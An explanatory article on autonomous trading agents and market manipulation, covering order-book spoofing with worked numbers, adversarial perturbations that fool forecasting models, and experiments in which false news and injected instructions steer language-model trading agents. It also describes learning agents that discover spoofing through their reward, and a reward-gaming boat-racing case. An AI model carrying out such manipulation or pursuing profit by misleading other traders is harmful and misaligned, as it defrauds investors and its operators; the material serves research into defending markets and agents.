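# Autonomous trading agents as targets and instruments of market manipulation

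## Trading programs, the order book and the forms of manipulation

A trading agent is a program that decides on and places orders in a financial market without a human approving each one. Market manipulation is, roughly, distorting a price, or the appearance of supply and demand behind it, to profit from the distortion. A trading agent can be the target of manipulation, as when someone feeds it false signals so that it buys or sells when it should not. It may also manipulate the market itself, because a person told it to or because it learned that manipulation is profitable. Banks and trading firms have run trading programs for decades. Since the spring of 2026, several American brokers have also let ordinary customers hand an account to a program that runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.

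### The order book

Most exchanges for shares and futures keep an order book, a live list of unfilled offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. A limit order carries a price: the trader will buy at that price or lower, or sell at that price or higher, and if nobody is willing to trade there the order waits in the book. A market order carries no price and trades at once against the best offers waiting. Here is an invented book for one share:

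| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.05 | 400 |
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 600 |

The best buying price (the bid) is $10.00, the best selling price (the ask) is $10.02, and the two cents between them are the spread. Suppose a market order to buy 500 shares arrives. It takes all 300 shares at $10.02 and another 200 at $10.03, for an average of $10.024, and the cheapest remaining offer is now $10.03. The price has risen without any news about the company, because one buyer used up the cheapest offers. Large investors therefore split big orders into small ones. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes programs that now do this splitting, speeding up or slowing down as the supply of waiting orders changes.

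Those waiting orders often come from a market maker, a firm that keeps limit orders on both sides of the book. In the example, it might bid $10.00 and ask $10.02, earning two cents on each share it both buys and sells. Its main risk is trading with customers who know more than it does. If they know bad news is about to break, they can sell it shares at $10.00 that will soon be worth less. According to the AFM, firms use self-learning models to forecast short-term price moves, and better forecasts let them quote narrower spreads and keep trading when prices are volatile.

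Programs can base such forecasts on the order book itself. A large volume of buy orders suggests that the price is about to rise, so a well-designed program raises its own quotes. But a limit order costs little or nothing to place, and a trader can usually cancel it any time before it fills. Market makers routinely cancel orders as prices move, so a cancelled order is not suspicious in itself.

### Rules, learning and language

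The oldest kind of trading agent follows written rules that a programmer or customer sets in advance. It might release a large order at a pace that tracks the market's volume. In an example from a law firm's commentary on LexBlog, it buys a set dollar amount of a security each time the price falls by a set percentage. Anyone who reads the code can work out how the program will respond to a given order book.

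A learning agent develops its strategy through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a very large scale, rather than following one written by a programmer. The programmer specifies what the agent can observe (the order book, recent trades, its own holdings), what it can do (place, change or cancel an order), and the reward, a number that scores the result. In trading, the reward is usually profit less costs. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, typically in a simulated market or on recorded data, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts it to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Because the reward may arrive many steps after the action that earned it, the agent can learn whole sequences, such as placing an order that looks pointless at the time but brings a better price a minute later.

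What an agent learns to do depends on its reward, which seldom captures everything the programmer wanted. AFM describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to win a boat-racing game. The agent ignored the finish line and drove in circles because this kept earning it bonus points.

In a language-model agent, a large language model reads text and market data and chooses the trade. The person or firm it trades for, called its operator, can state a goal in ordinary English and leave the strategy to the model. To carry out the trade, the model must connect to a broker, commonly through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes AI agents in general as systems that plan, decide and act without predefined rules. It lists "trade execution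 agents" among the types that brokers are beginning to explore.

In practice, these designs mix. A language-model agent can test a simple rule on past prices, find that it would have made money, and then trade on it, so that the orders come from a written rule that no human wrote. The distinction is still useful because it shows how an agent can be manipulated. False prices and orders can affect any program that reads market data, and false text can also affect one that reads news and social media.

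### Orders, trades and information

Order-based manipulation misleads other traders with orders. Its best-known form is spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before anyone fills them, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. Suppose a trader wants to sell 500 shares in the book above. Selling at once would bring $10.00 for the first 200 and $9.99 for the rest. Instead, the trader enters buy orders for 5,000 shares at $9.99, just behind the best bid. This raises the total on the buy side from 1,200 shares to 6,200, while the sell side stays at 1,200. Programs that read this as demand raise their bids to $10.01, and the trader sells them all 500 shares and cancels the buy orders. The trader gains only $8, so a spoofer has to trade in larger size or repeat the tactic to make a worthwhile profit.

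Trade-based manipulation uses real buying or selling to move a price, and the manipulator profits elsewhere or later. Suppose the share last traded at $10.00, and a trader holds a contract that pays out according to the day's closing price on 100,000 shares. Just before the close, the trader buys all 1,200 shares on offer for $12,041, and the day's last trade is at $10.05. The contract is now worth $5,000 more. If the same bids are there the next morning, the trader can sell the 1,200 shares for $11,984, a loss of $57. Every order was genuine and was filled, so someone looking only at the share's order book would see an eager buyer. They would have to know about the contract to recognize the manipulation.

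Information-based manipulation moves a price by spreading false or misleading statements. In the simplest case, a person buys shares, circulates a forged takeover announcement, and sells to those who believe it. In April 2025, an account on X with just over 1,100 followers posted that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. AFM reports that the S&P 500 swung within minutes from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%, before the White House denied the rumour and the gains disappeared. AFM treats this as a case of unverified information and does not show that anyone planted the post for profit. It attributes part of the swing to trading models that processed the post, but does not separate their orders from those of people who believed it. The episode is good evidence that a false post can move a whole market, but weaker evidence of how much of the movement came from programs.

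### Targets and instruments

An agent is a target when someone creates a false order, price or text for it to act on. A deceived agent may be doing exactly what its operator would have wanted if what it read had been true, and the harm comes from the false information.

An agent is an instrument of manipulation when its own orders or messages manipulate the market. An operator can direct it to do this by writing a spoofing rule into the code or by telling a language model to push up a share price by any means, which is an old form of misconduct carried out with a new tool. A misaligned agent, by contrast, pursues profit by means its operator neither ordered nor wanted. AFM describes how a learning agent could come to do this. A program whose goal is to sell may learn that entering buy orders first prompts others to buy and improves its selling price. Training then reinforces the habit because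 it is profitable, without checking whether the orders mislead anyone. Ruppert likewise counts badly designed rewards among the risks of AI agents, since an agent may optimise its decisions in ways that harm investors or markets.

The directed agent and the misaligned one can look identical to an exchange watching the order flow. They differ in what the humans behind them knew and wanted, which is a problem for any rule that depends on a trader's purpose, such as the US prohibition of spoofing. Some cases fall in between, as when an operator who never asked for manipulation notices the pattern in the agent's records and leaves the agent running because it makes money.

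A program with written rules will manipulate only if someone wrote manipulation into the rules, or wrote them so carelessly that they amount to it. Learning agents and language-model agents can manipulate without such rules. Agents can also be both the manipulators and the targets in a single scheme. If an agent had entered the 5,000-share order in the spoofing example and other agents had raised their bids in response, the deceived agents would have made all the purchases at the inflated price.

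### Who uses trading agents now

Conventional algorithmic trading is routine. AFM found in a 2023 study that machine learning was widespread in algorithmic trading. It also cites a 2024 Mercer Investments survey in which 43% of investment managers already used AI to bring sources such as news, social media and satellite images into their models. AFM distinguishes these uses from fully autonomous trading by AI agents, which in April 2026 it called "not widespread" and typically subject to human-designed approvals.

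On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a US broker popular with small investors, launched a test version of Agentic Trading, for shares only. Customers connect an AI agent of their choice through the Model Context Protocol and put money into a separate account. The agent can trade only with that money, but LexBlog lists the customer's other accounts, positions, balances and order history among the data it receives. Customers are notified of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time, but they can also set it to trade without asking first. Robinhood states in its disclosures that it does not supervise these agents and that customers bear the risk.

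Semafor's *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks* called the launch the first of its kind for retail investors. That depends on whether one counts Agents, a rival product from the broker Public. The chronology in Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, written for the comparison site Finder, dates the first rollout of Agents to 31 March. Public keeps its agents inside its own system and asks customers to approve an agent before it goes live, whereas Robinhood accepts outside agents. The crypto exchange Coinbase followed on 11 June with Coinbase for Agents, which works within limits that the user sets on trade size and spending. SoFi launched Composer in late June. Composer runs on rules that the customer chooses and can test on past data, so it is close to the oldest kind of trading program. Robinhood soon added options, and on 1 July it confirmed that crypto would come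 next. Another crypto exchange, Kraken, said it would build its next app around agentic trading while keeping a human in the loop. Finance Magnates' *Robinhood Launches AI Agent Accounts for Automated Trading and Payments* also mentions Liquid's Co-Invest, which lets users place trades from inside ChatGPT or Claude.

The best adoption figures come from Robinhood (2026), which reported on 29 September that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is roughly 200 uses a day per account. But a use may be only a price check, and an open account may be idle, so neither figure measures how many trades agents place or how many of those they place without approval.

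The same announcement introduced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside the app with no outside software. Robinhood described the feature as coming soon to eligible US customers, and two days later PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) still described it as a future release. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported a potential audience in the millions and a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models, but its title overstates how far the rollout had progressed. By default, the customer must approve each trade, so a Robinhood Agent becomes a trading agent in the strict sense only when its owner switches that setting off. Another planned feature, Loops, would let the agent carry out a strategy around the clock as a standing instruction. Robinhood also announced paid data feeds for these agents, including one that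 tracks emerging stories about thousands of US stocks in social media chatter. If a customer subscribes to that feed, the agent's trades may depend indirectly on what strangers post.

Expectations are higher in crypto markets. Ang (2026) reported in October, in *Who's trading your crypto?*, that bots were already trading on crypto exchanges. Alex Svanevik, head of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, told Ang that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. Svanevik works in the industry, and four months of growth in Robinhood's accounts is too short a record to test his forecast.

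Professional desks have been slower to let agents trade without human approval. In November 2026, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have a stake in that answer, but other reporting is consistent with their view. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, found that nearly half of the firms in a survey had generative AI in production, but with little autonomy. At the Swiss bank UBS, agents can execute trades only after a human adviser has approved the transaction, according to InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*.

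*AI could shrink trader roles* reports that markets heads at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm already see hedging, the management of risk positions and bond trading as ready for automation. It also reports that one executive imagined replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. In *Tale of two halves*, Morgan quotes Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, as claiming that agents already finish in hours or days what takes employees with doctorates weeks or months. Griffin was talking about skilled work in general, however, and did not claim that Citadel lets agents trade on their own.

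## How false orders and trades mislead trading programs

A program that forecasts prices from the order book uses only the prices and sizes of orders. This data doesn't show whether a trader intends to trade, so a false order can affect the forecast as much as a real one.

### Imbalance in a worked example

Many short-term forecasts use a number called imbalance, which compares the two sides of the book:

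imbalance = (shares bid for − shares offered) / (shares bid for + shares offered)

Order book imbalance runs from −1, when there are only sell orders, to 1, when there are only buy orders. Traders have long used it to predict the direction of the next trade or price change, according to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025). The simplest version counts only orders at the best bid and ask, where spoofers seldom place false orders because somebody might fill them. Broader versions count several price levels, so they can include false orders placed further from the best prices.

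Suppose traders are bidding for 500 shares at $10.00 and offering 500 at $10.02. A market-making program forecasts the price by adding 2 cents times the order imbalance, excluding its own orders, to the midpoint of $10.01. It will buy at any price at least one cent below that forecast. A trader who wants to sell 500 shares then enters bids for 4,500 shares at $9.99.

| | Shares bid for | Shares offered | Imbalance | Forecast | Program's bid |
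|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 500 | 0 | $10.010 | $10.00 |
| With the false bids | 5,000 | 500 | 0.82 | $10.026 | $10.01 |
| After cancellation | 500 | 500 | 0 | $10.010 | $10.00 |

The forecast rises by about 1.6 cents. The program would now pay up to $10.016, but this exchange accepts only whole cents, so it bids $10.01. The spoofer sells it 500 shares for $5,005, which is $5 more than an honest sale would have brought, and cancels the false bids. The program could resell the shares for $5,000, so it has lost the $5 that the spoofer gained. Anyone else who sold to the program in that interval got an extra cent a share, while a genuine buyer waiting at $10.00 lost a place in the queue.

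The spoofer also risks having to buy the shares. If a very large seller arrives before the spoofer cancels, the spoofer ends up with 4,500 unwanted shares bought at $9.99, and would lose $405 if the price fell to $9.90.

The same false bids have much less effect in a fuller book. With 5,000 genuine shares on each side, they raise the imbalance to only 0.31 and the forecast by only 0.6 cents. The program would pay up to $10.006, so it still bids $10.00, and the spoofer gains nothing.

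Real trades can also mislead a program, even when nobody enters a false order. Suppose a program raises its quotes by a cent after every purchase, whatever the size. A trader who bought a single share ten times would raise the quotes by ten cents, and could then sell the program 1,000 shares in one order for $100 more than before the purchases. Prosecutors have brought cases over the exploitation of live programs, including one in Norway involving the firm Timber Hill and one in the United States involving bots that trade on a blockchain.

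Real order books contain the signal that the program in the example relies on. Fabre and Challet trained a small neural network on Coinbase orders for bitcoin and ether to predict price changes over the next second. When they added hypothetical orders to its input, large buy orders near the best price raised the predicted price, and large sell orders lowered it. The effect was weaker for orders farther from the best price. Bitcoin orders also changed the forecast for ether.

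Based on these forecasts, 31% of large orders over four days in December could have spoofed the market. (The paper gives the year as 2024 in one place and 2022 in another.) That figure measures the opportunity for spoofing, and many of those orders may have been genuine. No one placed the hypothetical orders in a live market. The experiment shows what a program trained on such data would predict from a large bid, which is the prediction a spoofer tries to produce.

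### Traders who read the book and traders who ignore it

If reading the order book exposes a program to spoofing, its owner might do better to ignore the book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) tests this in an agent-based model, a simulated market in which many simple programs trade with one another. The market has one security, whose underlying value fluctuates around a fixed average. Either 28 or 65 ordinary traders arrive at random times over 10,000 steps. On each arrival, a trader gets an imprecise reading of the underlying value and places an order for one unit. Traders also have private reasons for wanting to hold more or less of the security.

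Some trading programs follow a strategy called zero intelligence. They estimate what the security is worth to them, then add or subtract a random margin to set a price. Because they make no forecasts from other traders' orders, false orders cannot change their estimates.

Others use heuristic belief learning, which does read the book. Before bidding, such a trader looks at recent orders and estimates the chance that a bid at a given price P will succeed:

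chance of success = S / (S + F)

S is the number of recent accepted bids at P or lower, plus the number of sell orders at P or lower. F is the number of unfilled bids at P or higher, since if a higher bid failed, a bid at P would presumably have failed too. The trader then chooses the price that maximises its profit on a successful purchase multiplied by the chance of success.

In a hypothetical example, a trader counts six successes and two failures for a bid at P and estimates a 75% chance of success. If a spoofer adds bids that count as 18 more failures, the estimate drops to 23%, so the trader bids higher. In the model, the spoofer keeps false bids for 200 units just behind the best bid. The book otherwise holds an average of 12 units on each side in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one.

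A simulation could make spoofing look dangerous simply because its traders were easily fooled. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by letting traders choose among eleven strategies, seven that ignore the order book and four that use it. They simulated each combination thousands of times, recorded what each strategy earned, and looked for equilibria, meaning mixtures in which no trader could earn more by switching. They did this for nine kinds of market, which differed in how sharply the underlying value moved and how precisely traders could observe it.

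Without a spoofer, some traders chose to read the order book in 16 of the 18 settings (nine kinds of market, each in two sizes). In the other two, the market was small, the underlying value moved sharply and traders could already observe that value fairly well, so they could learn little from old orders. In the 16 settings where some traders read the book, access to it generally brought prices closer to the underlying value. It also raised total surplus, the model's measure of the ordinary traders' combined gains from trading.

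The next runs added a spoofer and kept everyone's strategy fixed. Each was paired with a run that had the same arrivals, values and preferences but no spoofer, so any difference came from the false orders. Prices rose in every kind of market that contained book readers. In the smaller market, the readers together lost an average of 184 units of surplus, while the traders who ignored the book gained 19 because they could sell to readers who were now overpaying. In the larger market, the readers lost 238 and the other traders gained 40. The net loss in each market was under 1% of the surplus that perfect trading would have produced. The spoofer made no trades in these runs, so the loss came entirely from worthwhile trades that went to the wrong people or never happened.

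The price distortion tended to grow in markets where readers outnumbered other traders. Each reader's higher bid became evidence for the next reader, and fewer independent traders were there to pull the price back down.

Wang and colleagues also tested a manipulator that bought at low prices, spoofed, and then sold. Its average profit was 206.1 in the smaller market and 50.5 in the larger one, compared with 201.8 and 46.3 for the same buying and selling without false orders. Spoofing consistently increased profit, but only by about 2% in the smaller market and 9% in the larger one.

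When ordinary traders could change strategy in response to spoofing, fewer of them read the order book, but in most markets some still did. Total surplus usually fell, although the effect was unclear in large markets where traders could barely observe the underlying value. Spoofed markets where some traders read the book still generally produced more surplus than markets where none did.

Spoofing works because orders usually reflect what people want to trade, which makes the order book worth reading. A single trader can escape spoofing by ignoring the book, and will even profit from the mistakes of those who read it. If everyone ignored it, a spoofer would have nobody to deceive, but prices would also lose the information that readers put into them.

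Exchanges might reduce the problem by hiding part of the order book. Wang and colleagues simulated a market that hides the best one, two or four price levels on each side. This pushes false orders further from the best prices and makes it harder for the spoofer to see when someone is about to fill them. Hiding one or two levels left ordinary traders better off in markets with small or moderate swings in value. In a market with large swings it did more harm than good, because hidden orders were out of date by the time they became visible. A spoofer who used small orders to uncover the hidden levels generally took on more effort and risk than the result was worth.

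### How liquidity changes the profit

Spoofing should be harder in a fuller book, because a false order of a given size changes the imbalance less. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* by adding a market maker to a similar simulation, with twelve traders who read the book and twelve who ignore it. Liquidity is the ability to trade large amounts quickly at little cost. The market maker supplied more of it by quoting a narrower spread and spacing its orders more closely, and the experiment covered nine combinations of spread and spacing.

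Three spoofers took turns in these markets. Each placed the same large false bid and differed only in the price at which it tried to sell. The baseline spoofer asked barely more than the underlying value. A tuned spoofer used whichever fixed markup had earned most in tests, and the last one learned its selling price by reinforcement learning. (Since the false bid was built in, this is no evidence that an agent would discover spoofing by itself.)

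All three spoofers made money in every market, but they made much less in liquid ones. In the most liquid market, the tuned spoofer did best by asking 10 ticks above the underlying value (a tick is the smallest possible price step) and selling often. In the least liquid market, it asked 140 ticks above that value and sold less often, at a much higher profit. Traders who read the order book generally lost money to the tuned and learning spoofers, most of all in illiquid markets. They often made money against the baseline spoofer because it sold to them at such low prices. Traders who ignored the order book gained in every market.

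The market maker weakens spoofing in two ways. Traders that read the order book see from the market maker's low-priced sell orders that a modest bid can succeed, which offsets the false evidence that they must bid high. The market maker also competes with the spoofer to sell, so if false bids push the price up, buyers reach the market maker's offers first and the spoofer has to charge less.

Speed also mattered, because these spoofers' false orders could be filled, unlike those of the spoofer in the earlier model. When the tuned spoofer arrived about three times as often, its profit rose by 34.5% in the most liquid market and 12.6% in the least liquid.

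The argument for liquidity as a defence has a weak point. The simulated market maker bases its quotes on the security's underlying value, which it can observe. It checks the best bid and ask only to keep its own orders from trading immediately, so false orders cannot change its estimate of what the security is worth. The market maker in the worked example took its forecast from the order book and was the victim. If real market makers raise their quotes along with everyone else, they will dampen spoofing less than this model suggests. Gu and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues that described liquidity as helping spoofers, because trades go through faster. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since the tuned spoofer sold more units in liquid markets but earned less on each.

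### Small changes that flip a forecast

The false orders so far have been large and crude, but machine-learning models can also be misled by small changes to their input that are calculated to produce a wrong output. Random changes of the same size would have almost no effect. Researchers first studied this weakness to "adversarial changes" in image recognition.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, looked for this weakness in models that read order books. They used 2019 Nasdaq records for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Each model used one minute of data to predict whether a price measure calculated from the book would rise, fall or stay roughly level over the next ten seconds. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

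Adding random orders worth more than $2 million to the recorded order book lowered the models' accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points. Adding about $24,000 of orders calculated to mislead the models cut one network's accuracy on Ford stock from 36.6% to around 7%. Errors that consistent are predictable, which makes the model more useful to a manipulator than one that guesses.

That result required an attacker who knew both the model and the future, which Goldblum and colleagues call entirely unrealistic. They therefore also computed fixed patterns of orders in advance and tested them on data, and in some cases models, that they had not used in the computation. For Ford, these patterns flipped between 9.5% and 40% of the previously correct forecasts while adding about 1% to the volume in the order book. Nvidia's shares cost about twenty times as much as Ford's and traded less, and its models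 were hard to fool even when the attacker knew both the model and the future.

In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) altered prices directly. Their three models used 25 minutes of share prices to predict whether the price would rise or fall over the next five, and were right about two-thirds of the time. Changes of roughly 0.02% of the share price, or a few cents on a $141 share, made the models predict a rise about 90% of the time, although the price fell in half of the test cases. Random changes of the same size altered how often the models predicted a rise by no more than two percentage points on average. A change calculated for one model usually worked on the other two, which shared much of their code.

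The experiment assumes that the attacker controls the data feed, through a dishonest broker or an intruder between the broker and the program, and does not trade. The threat is therefore as much a computer security problem as a market conduct one. To carry out the same attack through the order book, someone would have to move the price.

Defences against the altered data had drawbacks. One detector missed it, and another raised too many false alarms. Retraining a model with altered examples making up 40% of the data cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on unaltered data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Comparing feeds from several brokers would expose a discrepancy, but it would require extra subscriptions, and ordinary timing differences would cause confusion. The loss of accuracy from retraining may be specific to forecasting. In hedging, where a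 program trades to offset the risk of a contract, *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) found that strategies trained on deliberately disturbed prices beat ordinary ones when the market behaved differently from the training data.

Later work has extended the finding to other models but has not settled whether it holds in live trading. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 experiment in which small changes spread over 30 days of prices distorted forecasts and trading profits. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate project with full access to a single model, doubled the slope of the model's share-price forecasts by changing daily prices by at most 2%.

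*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) identifies a more basic difficulty with earlier attacks, which calculate a separate change for each stretch of data. In a continuous feed those stretches overlap, so the price at 10:15 belongs to many of them, and an attacker cannot alter it differently for each. Nehemya and colleagues tested their attack on separately sampled 25-minute stretches, so their success rates may overstate what an attacker could sustain on a continuous feed.

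### From simulated traders to live markets

Researchers can test deception on recorded market data, which has realistic prices, but the traders in the recording cannot respond to a new order. Traders in a simulation can respond, though the simulated market may not resemble a real one. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a test of controls on trading agents, replays real price paths in addition to running a simulation, because its simple simulated order book does not reproduce the known statistical patterns of real markets.

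Simulations with simple traders make causes easy to trace. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) examines a related simulation whose traders do not learn, adapt or predict anything, so spreads and gains can come only from the way orders interact. But such traders also never learn to recognise manipulation. Wang and colleagues' equilibrium analysis partly addresses this, though their traders could choose only from a fixed list of strategies. A real firm that kept losing money to vanishing bids could discount any order much larger than those around it, or stop quoting for a while. The model's spoofer also had an unrealistic advantage, since it reacted instantly and its false orders could never be filled.

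These models are therefore better evidence of how spoofing works, and of who gains and loses, than of how much money is at stake. Data from real markets support some of their findings. Wang and colleagues cite a study of account-level records from the Korea Exchange, which found that spoofers favoured volatile shares in small companies. That fits the finding that thin markets are easier to move. Fabre and Challet cite research on Taiwanese index futures which found that spoofing was profitable and destabilising, but more likely when trading was busy.

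The damage from spoofing is hard to measure in a live market because no one can observe the same market without the spoofer. Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, used a program to place about $200 million of orders before the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The US futures regulator concluded that these orders had caused large imbalances in the order book. Later research has questioned whether they caused the crash.

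## How false news misleads language-model agents

At 1:07 pm New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The main US share indices fell about 1% within minutes. KQED (2013) cited a Reuters estimate that the drop reduced the value of the S&P 500 by $136.5 billion. Oil prices and US government bond yields also fell, according to the Associated Press (2013), which announced at 1:12 that the post was false. Memmott (2013) reported that the Dow Jones index was well above the previous day's close by 1:45.

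The post appeared to come from a trusted news agency, and users retweeted it 4,000 times in under five minutes. Trading programs may have done much of the selling, but the University at Buffalo (2015) cautioned that nobody knows for sure what caused the fall.

Many trading programs scan social media posts for keywords and estimate whether a share price will rise or fall. In one experiment, researchers misled stock-prediction models by changing a single word in a retweet (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, 2022). A language-model agent works out what a report means for a company, so it can act on events that no programmer listed in advance, and a false report of any such event can mislead it. If the operator lets the agent trade without approval, there is also no person who might delay the trade for five minutes to wait for a correction.

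### Injected instructions and false evidence

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the day's news as one stream of text. An attacker can exploit this by planting a command in a web page or post, hoping the model will follow it as if it came from the operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

False news can mislead an agent without changing the operator's instructions. Suppose an operator tells an agent to trade on company news, and someone posts a false report that police have arrested a chief executive. An agent that sells the company's shares in response is following its instructions. A filter that looks for text giving the agent orders would not catch this report, because it contains none.

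Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, compared the two kinds of attack on the same agent. They built it from about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, and instructed it to follow price trends and hold one position at a time. For each decision, the agent receives daily prices for one stock, technical indicators (numbers calculated from past prices that traders read as signals), its current holding, its buying power and a block of news. It responds with buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. The attacker can post text on a public channel that the agent reads, but has no access to the agent itself.

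Wang and Saxena first recorded the agent's decision without any false text, then added the text and ran it again:

attack success rate = runs in which the action or number of shares changed / all runs with the added text

The model's answers can vary slightly between runs, so a control test repeated the decision without the false news 150 times at the same randomness setting. The decision never changed. This rules out chance, but not the possibility that adding any text, true or false, would have affected some decisions.

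For their main comparison, Wang and Saxena wrote 25 pieces of false information and 20 injected instructions and ran each one ten times on each of 15 US stocks, for 6,750 runs. Further tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

| Added text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A false fact about the company | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| One claim that seems to come from several sources | 62% |
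| One-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| Vague talk of changing sentiment | 51% |
| All false information | 62% |
| All injected instructions | 14% |

The gap between 62% for false information and 14% for instructions slightly overstates the agent's resistance to instructions. A quarter of the instructions were attempts to misuse the agent's tools, and this agent had none. Excluding those attempts, the rate for instructions rises to 16%, still about a quarter of the rate for false information.

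Two false claims changed the decision on every stock in all ten runs. One was that a chief executive had been arrested, and the other was that a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue. Ten runs on one stock are nearly repeats of each other, so Wang and Saxena treat the result as 15 successes out of 15, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

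### What made a false report work

The arrest report worked because of how it presented the claim. When Wang and Saxena removed either its named source or its urgent wording, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the alleged event was the same. Hedged wording cut success by 60% to 80% across the reports they tested. They tested each report on only one stock, with five runs per version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) found that the claimed publisher made no difference to language models that forecast events. Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents give weight to attribution that forecasting models ignore, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

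The agent checked which company a report was about. A false report about one company changed its decision on another only 7% of the time, mostly when the two were in related businesses. But the agent did not check the claim against other news, and the false report's success rate stayed at 100% even with up to 240 other headlines added. These headlines were invented items about the wider market, though, and none contradicted the false report.

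Success also depended on what the agent would otherwise have done. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when it would have held, but only 12% when it would have bought. According to Wang and Saxena, such indicators can create a reason to trade where there was none, but cannot outweigh real ones that already favour a purchase. False facts changed 69% of hold decisions and 100% of buy decisions. These figures compare different companies on one day, so some of the difference may come from the companies. The agent would have held both Microsoft and Amazon, yet false information changed 34% of its decisions on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon.

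When the agent already owned a stock, the measured success rate was zero. The agent was already planning to sell and the false text did not change that plan, so the result is not evidence that the agent resisted the false text.

Because any change of decision counts as a success, a high success rate might mean that false news confuses the agent more than it steers it. Another 990 runs tested this with reports modelled on real kinds of events, such as takeovers and drug approvals. Of the 543 decisions that changed, 474 (87%) went in the direction the report implied. In 60 of the other 69, bad news made the agent drop a planned purchase. Only vague talk about a stock's prospects produced nearly random changes, 52% of them in the intended direction. False good news generally worked better than false bad news. An invented report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions and one of weak earnings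 changed 22%, probably because the agent usually owned nothing it could sell.

False news can control an agent's trades without making its owner lose money. Wang and Saxena ran the agent over two months of past prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its owner's money and $10,000 borrowed. Each piece of false good news led it to buy $16,000 to $17,000 of stock. Repeating the false good news throughout the period left the account an average of $1,309 better off than in the run without false news, mostly because one of the six stocks rose sharply, but it also exposed the owner to larger losses along the way. Repeated false bad news cost the owner an average of $309. The agent decided once a day, and its orders could not affect the recorded prices, so the experiment can't show what such trades would do in a live market.

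### Larger models and teams of agents

A more capable model might be misled by fewer kinds of false news. Invented indicators and false agreement between sources changed none of the decisions made by GPT-4o, the larger version of the model in the main test. It could check both against the real indicators it had received. It had no data for checking false facts about a company, and these changed 93% of its decisions.

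Overall, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, and 44% of the time against GPT-4o. Wang and Saxena conclude that reasoning is no defence, but the results varied by type of attack. GPT-5 resisted false facts better than GPT-4o did. They changed only 43% of its decisions, and none of those it made while holding no position. Invented indicators succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-5 and 0% of the time against GPT-4o. Both tests were small, with five attacks on five stocks and three runs of each.

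The effect of the false text also depended on how the experimenters presented it. In most runs they labelled it as adversarial, which a model could use as a warning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item. When the same items appeared as ordinary headlines, they changed 46% of Claude's decisions and 60% to 72% of the decisions made by three cheaper models from OpenAI and Google. An operator who tested only with labelled items would have concluded that Claude was immune.

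Wang and Saxena mostly used cheap models because they argue that a small investor needs fast and inexpensive decisions. But Robinhood's customers can connect any agent they choose, and many will pick a model much stronger than GPT-4o-mini. The 62% figure is a poor estimate of how often the best current models would fail. The result on false facts should hold up better as models improve, since a model cannot determine by reasoning alone whether an arrest took place.

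Some developers split the decision among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three such designs against the single agent on eight stocks:

| Design | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to a coordinator, which advises the trader | 9% |
| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then the trader decides | 74% |

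In every run of all three designs, the false story appeared in the output of at least one intermediate agent, but the designs differed in whether the trader acted on it. In the design with a coordinator, the trader received a cautious summary that set the false report beside other evidence. In the debate, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until it looked like a consensus.

A team could score well by trading less. To check for this, Wang and Saxena compared each design's decisions with those it made on clean news, and the coordinator's rate stayed at about 10%. But the clean news led to a trade on only one stock in eight and included no true report as dramatic as an arrest, so a team that ignored a false report of an arrest might also ignore a true one.

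### Other tests of false text

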